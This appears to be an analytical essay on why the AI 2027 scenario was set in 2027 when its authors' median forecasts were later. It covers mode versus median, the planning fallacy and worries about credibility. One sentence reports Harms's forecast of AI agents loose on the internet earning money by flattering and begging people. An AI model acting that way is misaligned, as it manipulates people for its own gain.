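In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), an Asterisk interview about his 2021 story, Kokotajlo described the method as building one best guess on another, "even though that meant we had to make a bunch of stuff up". By this description, AI 2027 is a step-by-step path.

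Lifland gave AXRP a less tidy account, which is probably closer to what happened. He said the team had not worked out in much detail what it was optimising for. Besides aiming for detail and plausibility, they were trying to keep the story from becoming too normal. So some events are in the story because they seemed the most likely next step, and others because the authors expected some upheaval and had to put it somewhere.

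The second kind of choice doesn't fit any definition of a mode, because a writer who adds a surprise to make a story more typical is deliberately moving away from the most probable path. Lifland thought that the team should probably have included more "crazy things". He also mentioned a drawback, that critics can pick out any such event and call it very unlikely, and they will usually be right about that exact event.

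Harms's essay shows roughly what a more eventful version would look like, because he went through AI 2027 month by month and wrote what he expected instead. He thought it "decently likely" that Taiwan would be under at least a blockade by August 2027, and he expected AI agents to be loose on the internet by then, earning money by flattering people and begging. He thought September was too early for a system as powerful as Agent-4, which the story has by that month, partly because general chaos and supply problems around Taiwan would have slowed progress. His version is more turbulent than AI 2027 and gives critics more to attack.

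The two endings complicate this further because the team chose them in different ways. It wrote the "race" ending first, without aiming at any particular conclusion. Lifland said that for the "slowdown" ending, the team asked what success would look like if it happened. The answer may be the most plausible route to success, but that route need not be likely. The team spent some time trying to write a more robust success that would still have worked if solving alignment had taken longer than a slowdown of two or three months, but had trouble producing anything that seemed realistic. Harms considered the race ending the only realistic one and thought the slowdown ending depended on "wildly optimistic miracles".

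Filan suggested to Lifland that readers should take the date, the general shape of the acceleration and the amount of strangeness as reasonable, and expect many of the specific details to be wrong. Lifland said that this was "pretty right". That description is more modest than "the most likely path", and it fits how the authors worked. They had a forecast for the year and could defend 2027 as the most likely one, but they had no comparable calculation for the story. In their notice on the website, they use the word "modal" only for the year, so people who call AI 2027 the authors' modal scenario are claiming more than the authors did.

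### Running a model on middle values

A forecaster can also get a central path from a computer model. The AI Futures Project model has many uncertain inputs, such as how quickly AI systems become able to do longer tasks, how fast computing power will grow, and how much AI's research taste improves with each advance. The forecaster supplies a range of possible values for each input. The computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing one value from every range and calculating when the milestones arrive.

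The forecaster can also set every input to its median and run the model once. This produces a single complete and consistent trajectory, which is much easier to describe than thousands of runs. The group used such runs "for ease of reasoning" when it compared its December 2025 model with the earlier one. But the date from such a run can differ from the median date across the full set of runs.

Setting every input to its median would give the same date as the median of all the runs if the model had only one uncertain input and raising it always moved the date in the same direction, because half of the input's possible values would give earlier dates than its median and half would give later ones. With two inputs, the dates can differ in either direction, depending on how the inputs combine. Suppose that AI can't automate coding until a company has both enough chips and the right training method,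 and that each has a 50% chance of being ready by the middle of 2028. With both inputs at their medians, the model gives mid-2028. But if the two are independent, both will be ready by then in only 25% of the runs, so the median of all the runs is later. If either one were enough by itself, coding would be automated by mid-2028 in 75% of the runs, and the median would be earlier.

Some inputs don't have a useful middle value. One of the models behind AI 2027 extended the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and the forecaster had to decide whether that length would double at a steady or an increasing rate. AI Futures Project reports that, with every other input at its median, the model gave September 2028 for the superhuman coder under steady doubling and January 2027 under accelerating doubling. A forecaster who gives acceleration a 55% chance still has to either include it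 in a single run or leave it out, so the run won't show the twenty-month difference. The newer model, with accelerating growth as its middle case, gave December 2031 for the same milestone.

This problem is more pronounced in the takeoff part of the newer model, where the question is whether, once AI has taken over AI research, each doubling of the speed-up it provides takes more or less time than the last. In the median-parameter run, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if research taste were the only thing improving. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get faster instead, and in 17% they shorten at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 takeoff model, where each took about 70% as long as the one before.

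If the first doubling takes a year and each one after it takes 20% longer than the last, ten doublings take about 26 years. If each takes 70% as long as the last, ten doublings take just over three years. The full model also includes growth in computing power and improvements in coding, so its takeoffs are faster than these sums. The forecaster gave runaway improvement from research taste alone a better than one-in-three chance, so a story based on a randomly drawn run would sometimes include it, but a story based on the median-parameter run would not.

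Even the median of all the runs may differ from the forecaster's own estimate. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's.

A writer also can't safely combine a date from one simulation with a takeoff from another, because the assumptions that bring early automation also tend to make the takeoff fast. Among the simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have doublings that shorten more sharply than in the AI 2027 takeoff model, about twice the share among all simulations. A story that put automated coding in 2027 and then followed the takeoff from the median-parameter run would pair an early date with a takeoff more typical of later ones. Kokotajlo, however, was not sure the model was right about this link. Part of him thought a later takeoff should be extremely fast, because companies would have accumulated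 vast amounts of computing power by the time it began.

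## Why a story built from likely steps tends to run early

A step-by-step path can also be too fast. Suppose AI must pass several milestones in turn on the way to superintelligence, and a writer gives each stage the length that seems most likely. Stage lengths, like arrival dates, are usually right-skewed, because a stage can overrun by far more than it can finish early. A few stages will probably run long, and the time saved on quick stages can't make up for them. The writer has left out these long delays, so the story usually finishes too soon.

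A story built from likely steps can run early even if all the writer's estimates are right. For the argument to hold, the stages must follow one another, their lengths must be right-skewed, and the writer must use the most likely length for each. The delays must also be at least partly independent, so that one slow stage doesn't mean all the others are slow too.

### Adding up five likely durations

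Suppose a milestone is five steps away, and each step has a median length of six months. The lengths follow a lognormal distribution, in which a step is as likely to take more than twice the median as less than half of it. The standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.7, so each step has about a two-thirds chance of taking between three and twelve months.

The mode of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by e^(−σ²), where σ is that standard deviation. Here the mode is 6 × e^(−0.49), or about 3.7 months. Each step has only a 24% chance of finishing that quickly. A writer who gives all five steps their most likely length gets a story of just over 18 months.

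| | Steps independent | All steps fast or slow together |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the story | 18 months | 18 months |
| Most likely total | 32 months | 18 months |
| Median total | 36 months | 30 months |
| Mean total | 38 months | 38 months |
| Chance of finishing as fast as the story | 2% | 24% |
| Total with a 10% chance of being exceeded | 56 months | 74 months |

(Sums of independent lognormal quantities have no simple exact formula, so most of the figures in the middle column are approximate.)

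If the steps are independent, the story's 18 months is half the median total and well below the most likely total, even though the writer chose the most likely length for each step. Only the means of the steps always add up to the corresponding figure for the total. The mean step takes 7.7 months, so the mean total for five steps is 38 months, whether or not they are independent. Adding the five medians gives 30 months, which is closer than adding the modes but still too early, because independent steps have only about a 30% chance of finishing by then.

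Cost estimators have long known about this problem. At a cost-estimating conference, the company MCR (2011) warned that most-likely costs "Don't Roll Up to the Most-Likely Cost". In *Fallacies and biases when adding effort estimates*, Jørgensen gives the example of ten software tasks that each most likely take 15 hours but take 20 on average. Together they have a 99% chance of taking more than 150 hours.

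Jørgensen also looked at data from 42 small and medium-sized software projects. The most common result was that a project took about as much work as its developers had estimated, but the average project took 42% more. For 440 smaller tasks at one company, the average excess was 16%. If the developers' estimates meant the most likely amount of work, which Jørgensen could not fully confirm, a manager who added up accurate "most likely" figures would run over by about those amounts. The mistake seems to be common, since only two of the 44 software companies he surveyed said what their estimates meant and added them correctly.

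### When delays are linked

If there were twenty independent steps of the same kind, the chance of finishing as fast as the story would fall below one in ten thousand. That result is suspicious, because a writer can add steps just by describing the same events in more detail. *An Overview of Correlation*, a paper on cost estimating, describes a similar problem with budgets. Dividing a project into more independent parts makes the total look more certain, because its relative spread shrinks with the square root of the number of parts. The actual totals of large, complex projects are spread much more widely than this and skewed to the right.

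Independence matters so much because it determines whether the delays fall in the same futures or in different ones. In the five-step example, each step has a 16% chance of taking more than a year, which is over three times what the story allows for it and would leave less than six months for the other four. If the steps are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them takes that long. If they all run fast or slow together, all five take that long in 16% of futures and none does in the other 84%. Linking the steps therefore makes the story's schedule much more achievable, but it also makes the worst delays longer.

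The lengths of real steps are probably partly correlated. If their logarithms have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the most likely total is about two years, the median is 33 months, and the chance of matching the story is roughly 14%.

Links usually come from a shared cause. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, gives an example from aircraft design in *Correlation between Cost Elements*. If the wing has to be longer, the plane will probably need a larger engine too, so both costs rise together. For AI, the shared cause could be how much computing power and research a given improvement takes, which would explain why early automation and a fast takeoff tend to go together. As Lifland told AXRP, if companies automate coding within a year, automating it can't have needed much more computing power or many new ideas, and the steps from there to superintelligence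 will probably need less too.

Lifland's forecast shows that he didn't think the link was complete. His median for the Automated Coder was early 2032, and his median for the time from there to TED-AI was about a year and a quarter. Adding these gives 2033, but his median for TED-AI was about 2035 because, as he explained, "you're adding two long-tail distributions". If the two stages always ran fast or slow together, the medians would have added up exactly, as they do in the right-hand column of the table. A story built from Lifland's medians would have reached TED-AI almost two years before his median date for it, and a story built from his modes would probably have reached it earlier still.

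### Harms and the planning fallacy

Max Harms made the argument less formally in his April 2025 MIRI essay, under the heading "Mode ≠ Median". He compared the step-by-step method to planning a software project or building a bike shed, where people imagine each stage going as it most plausibly would and the result is often "wildly out of touch with reality". He called this the planning fallacy, psychology's term for believing that one's own project will go to plan even though most similar projects have run late.

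Harms also argued that surprises such as firm regulation or the collapse of civilisation could slow AI down by more than surprises such as a hardware breakthrough could speed it up. He therefore put the "median narrative" around 2030 or 2031, about three years after the story's date, and expected people to look back on AI 2027 as too fast.

The planning fallacy and the arithmetic of skewed steps are separate problems, though Harms treats them as one. Because of the arithmetic, a story built from modes finishes before the writer's median even when all the writer's estimates are correct. The planning fallacy is an error in the estimates. Someone who underestimates how long each step will take is likely to give a median that is also too early, so the planning fallacy can't by itself explain a gap between a forecaster's story and median. It could explain one if the forecaster imagined everything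 going smoothly while writing the story but allowed for trouble when giving the median.

### What the experiments found

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross first studied 37 psychology students at a Canadian university who were close to finishing their theses. On average, the students predicted they would submit in 33.9 days but took 55.5, not counting four who still hadn't submitted two semesters later. Only 30% finished by their best-estimate date. The researchers also asked for a date assuming that "everything went as poorly as it possibly could", and fewer than half the students met even that one.

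Part of this may be because the students gave their most likely date, which is not a fallacy. Many of them finished within five or ten days of their estimate, almost none finished much earlier, and some finished much later. People who correctly named their most likely date would produce the same pattern, and in the five-step example a step has only a 24% chance of finishing by its mode. But a student who understood this would not expect to be on time. In a second study, about a hundred students were on average 74% certain of finishing an academic task by the date they gave, but only 37% of them did.

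Buehler and colleagues then asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the work and imagined progress, 3% were about possible problems, and 7% were about past experience. Harms pictured scenario writing in much the same way.

Reminding students of the past helped only if they had to apply it. In a fourth study, 123 students predicted when they would finish an hour-long computer exercise:

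| What students did before predicting | Predicted | Actual | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 29% |
| Recalled how late they usually finished such work | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 38% |
| Also described how this task could end up finishing at their usual time | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 60% |

The last group's predictions were right on average because the exercise replaced some early errors with late ones. Individual predictions were no more accurate and still missed by about two days.

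Describing more problems does not necessarily lead people to predict a later finish. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) tested this. In the first experiment, 81 students described how they would complete an assignment. Some wrote a best case, some a worst case and some a realistic account. The realistic accounts mentioned 0.5 problems on average, compared with 0.1 in the best cases and 5.9 in the worst. All three groups then made much the same prediction of when they would really finish, and two-thirds of the students finished later than they had predicted.

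The students seem to have written their worst cases and then ignored them. In a later experiment, changing the order of the scenarios made little difference to the students' predictions. Making the pessimistic scenarios more plausible also made little difference in an experiment with 98 students who had tax returns to file. But the pessimistic scenarios strongly influenced another 98 students, who read the tax scenarios and predicted when the writers would file. Those who read an optimistic scenario expected the writer to file about 22 days before the deadline, while those who read a pessimistic one expected about 6 days. Newby-Clark and colleagues concluded that people disregard bad scenarios about their own tasks because they want to finish early.

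These findings don't apply directly to AI 2027. Its authors were forecasting other people's work, and in Buehler and colleagues' last study, observers who did that overestimated how long it would take. They expected the computer exercise to take 8.5 days, but it took 6.8. The authors also feared the outcome they were describing, so wishful thinking is an unlikely reason for an early date. An AI company forecasting its own research is in a position much closer to the students'. The habit of thinking about how the work will get done, and not about what will get in the way, might still apply, since anyone who writes a story about progress has to think a lot about how it happens. But a student's essay is very different from the research of an entire industry, and Newby-Clark and colleagues cautioned that their results might not apply to group projects or to organisations with formal scenario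 methods.

### Overlapping steps, faster research and lucky surprises

A fixed sequence is also too simple, because AI companies can work on several things at once. The effect on the argument depends on whether all of them must succeed. Suppose two of the five steps run at the same time and both are necessary. The pair is complete only when the slower step is. If the steps are independent, that takes a median of 8.8 months, compared with about 13 months if one follows the other. But a writer who gives each step its mode now allows only 3.7 months for the pair, so the story falls short by a larger proportion than when the steps run in sequence.

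If either step would be enough, the faster one sets the date, and the median is 4.1 months, barely longer than the mode of a single step. With three independent routes the median is 3.4 months, so a story that uses the mode is slightly too slow. Rival companies pursuing the same milestone are alternative routes of this kind. AI 2027 follows one leading company, whereas Harms thought the leading American companies were close together and would remain so, partly because researchers change employers and talk to each other at parties. This exchange between companies also makes their delays correlated, so three companies shorten the median less than three independent routes would.

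AI may also speed up the later steps. In the takeoff model behind AI 2027, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need for each stage and divided by the speed-up that AI would provide. Lifland gave an example on AXRP, using figures he only vaguely remembered. If a stage would take humans three years and AI makes research five times faster, the stage takes about seven months. Suppose AI makes the last two of the five steps five times faster. The story then takes about 12 months instead of 18, and the median total falls from 36 months to about 24, so the story is still only about half as long as the median.

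The speed-up also widens the gap between early and late outcomes. If automation comes soon, it speeds up every later step. If it doesn't, Lifland expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow a lot in the 2030s, which would delay the remaining steps further. He said his forecasts would be significantly earlier without this slowdown. This is a reason to expect a right-skewed distribution of dates for AI specifically, and it doesn't depend on a comparison with theses or software.

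Harms is right about the size of surprises, but the median depends more on how often delays happen. A 10% chance of a twenty-year ban on AI research moves the median hardly more than a 10% chance of a three-year ban. The size of delays matters more when there are several surprises, because one long delay can outweigh a number of small gains. Some lucky surprises also save considerable time. In the five-step example, a discovery that made two steps unnecessary would save about 15 months on average.

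The remaining premise is that writers use the most likely duration. Taken literally, this has the strange consequence that writers should allow the least time for whatever they understand least, because the mode of a lognormal distribution gets earlier as uncertainty grows and the median stays the same. Lifland's median for the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence was two years, and he gave a 20% chance to ten years or more. A lognormal curve that fits those two figures peaks at less than three weeks. By contrast, Bernhardsson (2019), in *Why software projects take longer than you think*, advises planners to look for the most uncertain tasks, because they will dominate the average completion time.

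Writers are unlikely to put superintelligence three weeks after automated coding for this reason. AI 2027 puts nine months between the two, compared with a middle estimate of thirteen months in its authors' takeoff forecast. So in practice "most likely" seems to mean a length of time that feels typical, which may be closer to the median than to the mode. Stories written this way should still tend to run early, but by less than the first calculation suggests.

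### Whether this explains AI 2027

The team took the year of AI 2027 from Kokotajlo's median, and the medians were later at publication because Kokotajlo had changed his mind and Lifland disagreed with him. The argument therefore explains neither the year nor the later medians. If the team had instead added up Kokotajlo's most likely durations, they would probably have arrived at a date before his median.

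Having a date in advance also limited the step-by-step method. A writer with no fixed date who decides that a stage needs another six months can move the ending. The AI 2027 team would have had to shorten something else or rewrite much of the story. Lifland said the takeoff forecast helped them decide how to space the milestones, so the method and its bias could still affect the pace within 2027, if not the choice of year.

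Kokotajlo's 2021 story is a better test, since he had no fixed ending to reach. Both of the dates that Alexander corrected in it were too late, whereas they should have been too early if likely steps always made a story run early. AI 2027 did run ahead of events in 2025, but by November 2026 its authors' forecasts had returned to 2027. The arithmetic describes a tendency, which a forecaster can easily cancel out by underestimating how fast the technology is moving.

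## Arguments for and against telling the earlier path

When AI 2027 came out, its authors knew that its events came earlier than their median dates. They have since argued that 2027 was well inside the range they considered plausible, that moving the story by a year would not have changed its lessons, and that they wanted it to express one person's view. Others have defended the choice because an early arrival leaves the least time to prepare and a definite year attracts attention. Critics think the date misled readers about what the authors believed, and that it could damage the authors' credibility just when they need it.

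### Is it disingenuous to choose the mode?

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, urged people to plan for a wide range of arrival dates instead of a single year. A commenter on the piece didn't understand why the AI 2027 team had chosen 2027 when Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They would have expected a story about 2029 or 2030, and found it a little disingenuous to use the most likely year instead.

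The commenter objected that the title could mislead readers even if everything the authors said was true. Most people who see a year in a title will assume that the writer expects the event by then, and few know that a modal year can have a low probability. The authors thought the event would more likely come later, and they could have foreseen what readers would assume. The commenter added that "roughly as expected" would mean a date between 2028 and 2031, and that the event would come in 2027 if every improvement arrived without a roadblock.

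Lifland replied that choosing the mode seemed fine to him as long as it fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writer was transparent about it. A story needs one date, and no single date can represent a wide forecast, so on this view honesty requires only that the date isn't extreme and that readers can find out where it falls in the forecast.

Lifland defended using the mode, with the percentiles as a check on it. Stretching this into a rule that any date between those percentiles is fair would exclude very little, because his own forecasts have such long tails that the range would cover several decades.

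AI 2027 passes this check more easily for the year than for the events. In an April 2025 reply to Randaly, Lifland said that every author gave at least about a 20% chance of superhuman coders by 2027, and that Kokotajlo gave nearly 50%. But in the story AI automates coding in March 2027, and someone who gives 20% by the end of December must give less by March, quite possibly under 15%. The story then has superintelligence arriving by December. Even assuming automated coding in March, the authors' takeoff forecast put the chance of that below 50%. An author who gave superhuman coders a 20% chance would therefore probably have given superintelligence 10% or less by December. Kokotajlo's probabilities were high enough for both events to pass, but his colleagues' may not have been.

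The team partly met the transparency condition. It published its forecasts next to the story, and Alexander's launch post said plainly that the authors' medians were later. However, AI Futures Project acknowledged in January 2026 that it had not reported those medians "very prominently". Lifland told AXRP that the team included two endings partly because a single one might have made the authors look more confident than they were. Both endings follow from the same 2027 takeoff, so they convey uncertainty about the outcome but not about the timing.

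Another commenter on Ord's essay, Linch, offered a friendlier reading of the gap. Someone might expect a project to take six months but describe only four months of work when asked to write it out step by step, because the other two months are for delays they can't name in advance. Linch thought a colleague could more easily follow and criticise the shorter account, and that AI 2027 was similar, with the later medians allowing for unexpected delays.

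This is a good reason to write such an account, although the team had taken its year from Kokotajlo's old median. It doesn't fully answer the charge, because the colleague knows that the four months leave out delays, while a reader who sees only "AI 2027" doesn't know that the year does too.

### Two forecasts that test the rule

Lifland's rule is easiest to accept when the mode and median are close together, as Kokotajlo's were. But a forecaster at the start of 2025 might give a milestone a 4% chance of arriving before 2027, a 12% chance in 2027, and just under 2% for each year after that. The mode would then be 2027 and the median 2045.

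During 2027 the running total rises from 4% to 16%, passing 15% at the end of November. Taken literally, the rule allows a story that reaches the milestone in December but not one that reaches it in June. This isn't a serious objection by itself, because Lifland said "roughly", but the result depends on a few percentage points that no forecaster can estimate reliably. If the chance of arrival before 2027 were 1% instead of 4%, the rule would exclude every story that reaches the milestone in 2027.

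Disclosing that 2027 is the mode wouldn't help readers much either. The statement would be true, but the forecaster would think there was an 84% chance that the milestone wouldn't be reached by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance that it still wouldn't be reached eighteen years later.

This forecaster could reasonably write about 2027 as a warning if they made the one-in-six chance as prominent as the date. They shouldn't put the year in the title or present the story as what they expect. Moving the arrival to 2045 would hardly be better, because that year has only a 2% chance and they would have to invent two decades of politics and technology to reach it. If they want to show what they think will probably happen, they can leave the arrival out, for example by ending the story in 2035 with the milestone still ahead, which has a probability of about 68%.

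Another forecaster thinks that today's methods will either succeed within a few years or fail, in which case researchers will need about a decade to develop something new. The forecast has two peaks:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | 4% | 4% |
| 2027 | 13% | 17% |
| 2028 | 16% | 33% |
| 2029 | 13% | 46% |
| 2030–2038 | 9% (1% a year) | 55% |
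| 2039 | 11% | 66% |
| 2040 | 14% | 80% |
| 2041 | 11% | 91% |
| Later or never | 9% | |

The median is at the end of 2033, in the trough between the peaks. A writer who thought the median was always the honest choice would set the story in a year to which the forecaster gives a 1% chance. They would also need to explain why the milestone arrived then, which neither of the forecaster's theories does. The stretched version of the rule also allows 2033, since no date is farther from the tails.

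The mode avoids the trough but is unstable. If the forecaster moves two percentage points of probability from 2028 to 2040, the mode jumps by twelve years while the median moves by two. The forecaster should tell one of the two likely stories, 2028 or 2040, and say that the other is nearly as probable. Because the odds are so close, the choice has to depend on something else, such as which story leaves readers less time.

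### Would a later date have taught the same lessons?

The authors' second defence, and part of their reason for not rewriting the draft, was that they wanted readers to understand how automated research could speed itself up, why companies and governments might race, and how developers could miss signs of misalignment. If that process works the same way in 2028, readers learn nothing more from the later date. In the comments on Randaly's critique, Vladimir Nesov similarly argued that a precise story contains pieces readers can reuse when they think about other possible futures, and that it shows which considerations matter most.

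Randaly's critique also gives a reason why a one-year difference might matter a great deal. AI companies were funding rapid growth with investors' money, and Randaly doubted that they could keep raising exponentially larger sums without making a profit. OpenAI's projected research and development budget for 2028 was $183 billion, more than the $155 billion that venture capitalists invested in enterprise software worldwide in 2024. If the money runs out in 2027, AI that would have arrived in 2028 at the current pace might not arrive until the mid-2030s or later. The story's lessons about a sudden race would apply only if AI arrived early.

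Lifland was very skeptical that the drop would be so steep. He expected AI close to AGI in 2027 to bring in more revenue and keep investors interested, even if growth slowed somewhat. Randaly answered that investors ultimately care about profit and that few of OpenAI's investors seemed to believe in AGI. Moving the story to 2028 would have changed little if Lifland was right, but the authors would have needed a different story if Randaly was.

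The size of the shift also matters politically. Kokotajlo's forecast, quoted in *Broad Timelines*, implied a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current American presidential term and a 35% chance during the next. Moving the story from 2027 to 2028 would have kept the same president, though with an election under way. Moving it to 2030 or 2031, nearer to the other authors' medians, would have put a new administration in charge of the decisions. The authors' defence is therefore fairly convincing for the one-year shift they considered, which would have matched Kokotajlo's median, but less convincing for the three- or four-year shift that would have matched Lifland's.

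An early date also brings forward the other figures in a story. Randaly objected that AI 2027 gave its leading company $140 billion in revenue in 2027, when OpenAI expected only $125 billion in 2029. Romeo Dean replied that the figure might even be low if AI progressed as it did in the story, but he agreed that it would be a poor median forecast for the real 2027. He called the story "a modal forecast", by which he meant a plausible story on the faster side of what the team expected. This is a looser use of the word than the website's. A reader can't tell from the revenue figure alone that it depends on the fast date. If the date turns out to be too early, many of the other predictions will probably look wrong too.

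### One person's view or an average

Lifland explained why the team had followed Kokotajlo more explicitly on *Broad Timelines* than he later did on AXRP. He said that AI 2027 was ultimately supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view, and that giving one person the final say seemed better than "design by committee". The team had few strong disagreements, and the other authors thought 2027 was plausible enough that they were happy to help.

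Averaging several people's forecasts often makes a number more accurate, but it can't improve an explanation. A date midway between two authors' forecasts can fall in a year when the predicted event is very unlikely, as can the median of a single forecast with two peaks.

This argument supports following Kokotajlo, but his median was 2028 by publication. It also makes disclosure more important, because readers could easily have assumed that all five people named on the story expected its dates. Lifland has since partly conceded the point, adding to his comment that it would probably have been reasonable for him to push for a date between his view and Kokotajlo's. He said he hadn't really considered it because 2027 seemed plausible and Kokotajlo was leading the project.

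### The case that leaves least time

Linch also argued that someone in a position to speak about AI should warn people of serious risks that could come much sooner than they expect, even if the chance is below 50%. Lifland said he had probably given this idea some weight, but he wasn't sure it had affected the decision. Alexander had made a similar point at launch, when he wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the team didn't "feel safe ruling out" such a fast outcome.

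This argument works only if an early arrival is reasonably likely, readers are neglecting it, and they can do something useful in the time available. Suppose a safety measure takes three years to put in place. Under the forecast in the first table of this report, which has a median in 2029, a government that began at the start of 2025 would have a 30% chance of finishing too late. One that aimed to finish on the median date would have a 50% chance of being too late, so planning for the median isn't cautious.

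One commenter on Ord's essay thought that most people working on AI risk should concentrate on short timelines. The commenter considered early arrival more dangerous and easier to plan for, because less will have changed by then. Work aimed at early arrival should also be useful if AI comes later, whereas work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early.

Ord put more emphasis on the value of slow projects. Under his forecast, a book has about a one-in-five chance of coming out too late to matter, which still leaves it with 80% of its expected value. He also thought that professionals in the field were already hedging strongly against AI arriving early. Another commenter disagreed, having seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment in time if AI came soon.

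The argument for choosing 2027 in particular seems weakest when the audience is the public. The commenter who raised the charge of disingenuousness pointed out that even 2030 sounds like science fiction to most people. A story about 2029 or 2030 would have surprised them too, and it would have been closer to the authors' medians. Alexander hoped at launch that the story would make "our 3-5 year timeline feel plausible", which from April 2025 means 2028 to 2030. But the story reached superintelligence in less than three years, so it presented a faster timeline than the one he wanted readers to take seriously.

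The argument also doesn't limit how early the date can be. If 2027 is a better warning than 2029 because it leaves less time to prepare, then 2026 is better still. Lifland's 15th percentile would provide a limit, but it comes from a judgement about what is plausible, not from the need to prepare.

### Attention now and credibility later

Linch suggested that the team was partly aiming for "memetic value", meaning how readily people would pass the story on. Lifland denied that this was an explicit consideration. Attention is still the benefit that outsiders mention most readily, and almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. It's hard to know how much the date contributed, since nobody published the same story with a different one. Lifland told AXRP that Alexander's rewriting had probably contributed a great deal to the story's success.

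Randaly objected about a week after publication that, on the authors' own forecasts, events would prove the warning false "immediately before it is needed". The authors wanted people to be ready for dangerous AI, which they thought would probably come after 2027. If they were right, 2027 would end without it, and the public would stop listening before it arrived.

The invented forecast from the first table gives an idea of how likely this is. In 30% of its futures, the milestone arrives by the end of 2027 and the warning succeeds. In 25%, it arrives in 2028 or 2029, when people have just watched the date pass, as Randaly feared. In the other 45%, it arrives later or never. The predicted date still turns out wrong, but the authors have more time to recover or were wrong about the danger altogether.

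A story set in 2029 would have the same weakness to a lesser degree. The milestone would have a 14% chance of arriving in the two years after the story's date, instead of 25%. But it would also have a 45% chance of arriving before 2029, while anyone relying on the story thought they had more time. No date removes both risks. Randaly's argument favours a later date if a false alarm does more harm than a late warning. A late warning would probably still be of some use, since someone who took a 2029 story seriously in 2025 would at least have started preparing.

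In response to the objection, Lifland said that 2027 seemed about as justified as 2028. But he sympathised with the worry about credibility and said the team plausibly should have lengthened the story.

The damage could also last well beyond a year or two. *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, a post on LessWrong, includes the worry that people concerned about AI will lose credibility for "crying wolf" if language models don't lead to superintelligence, even though the danger could still be real five to fifteen years later. Someone who publicly expects a later arrival wished more prominent people would say the same, so that somebody would still be credible afterwards. That person wasn't sure credibility works this way, because failed predictions often seem to do little harm to the people who make them.

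Some of the harm came before 2027 began. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) included AI 2027 under a heading that ran together the years 2027, 2028 and 2030, and quoted Kokotajlo's statement that his timelines had grown longer. The authors were embarrassed for changing their minds in public, as forecasters ought to, and the year in the title made the change easy to mock. However, nobody can test Randaly's prediction until 2027 is over.

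### The title

The work of revising the draft was a reason to leave it unchanged, but it doesn't explain why the title includes the year. The team could have kept every event in 2027 and left the year out of the title.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, criticized the title in the discussion under his post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). He said he shook his head when he saw the title, because the authors were "sacrificing credibility come 2027" to look like prophets. He added that they had made short-term gains at the expense of "more cooperative actors". This goes further than Randaly's objection, because if the public lumps together everyone who warns about AI, a failed date also harms people who never gave one, while the authors get most of the attention. Yudkowsky said he hadn't complained before because he didn't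 expect it to do any good.

Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had asked. They had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice early in the project, before choosing a name, and for a while Kokotajlo had argued for "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Yudkowsky accepted that his silence might have been a mistake.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed with Yudkowsky on the principle, arguing that people who believe AI will arrive that soon should say so loudly, so that others treat the problem as urgent and so that they can be corrected if it doesn't happen. This is a good defence of Kokotajlo, who gave 2027 a high probability, but a weaker one of his co-authors, who mostly expected a later date. Another participant pointed out that Yudkowsky had hinted at dates himself, with a bet about 2030 and a tweet suggesting that young children might not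 live to reach kindergarten. Leaving the year vague makes it harder to show that a prediction failed, but it doesn't necessarily make the warning more careful.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak thought the authors' timelines were too aggressive but told Kokotajlo not to worry about the title. He reasoned that nobody will hold the year against them if AI has advanced so far by the end of 2027 that nobody still expects it to remain a "normal technology". If it hasn't, calling the story "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped. The first point is persuasive, since few people will quibble about a year during an upheaval. But the second is wrong in the case that worried Randaly, in which AI still seems fairly normal at the end of 2027 and then accelerates over the next two years. "AI 2029" would have helped then, because its date would not yet have passed.

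Kokotajlo later looked up the survey the team had used to choose the name and found it slightly different from what he remembered. He had ranked "What 2027 Looks Like", named after his 2021 story, first, "Crunchtime 2027" second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third. He recalled that the third title had once been his second choice, but discussions before the survey had convinced him that the title should be short and include "27". In hindsight, he thought it was the only one of the three that would have been better than "AI 2027". Kokotajlo and colleagues used it as an unofficial subtitle when they posted the story on LessWrong.

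Other people in the discussion were divided on the title. One considered it much healthier. Another objected that it would have been misleading, because the story has only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence looks like and is mostly about how and when powerful AI arrives. The title might not have got rid of the date either, since the web address listed next to it in the survey was superintelligence2027.com.

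## How readers misread 2027 and what notices the authors added

When AI 2027 went online, the year was in its title and web address, but Kokotajlo and colleagues told readers in a footnote that their median date for AGI was somewhat later than the date in the story. The footnote was attached to the second sentence of the introduction, where they called the scenario "our best guess". Many people who wrote about the scenario over the next year and a half either missed the later date or didn't see why it mattered. The authors responded by moving the footnote, adding a note to the foreword, and eventually publishing a list of the press's mistakes.

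### The launch footnote and a predicted backlash

Readers who went looking could also find the later dates elsewhere. The timelines supplement had a table of the authors' overall forecasts, and Alexander gave his launch post on Astral Codex Ten the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In an interview soon after publication, Kokotajlo interrupted the discussion of the story to say that he was now guessing "more like 2028 instead of 2027". But someone who only visited the website, or only heard its name, would have missed all of this.

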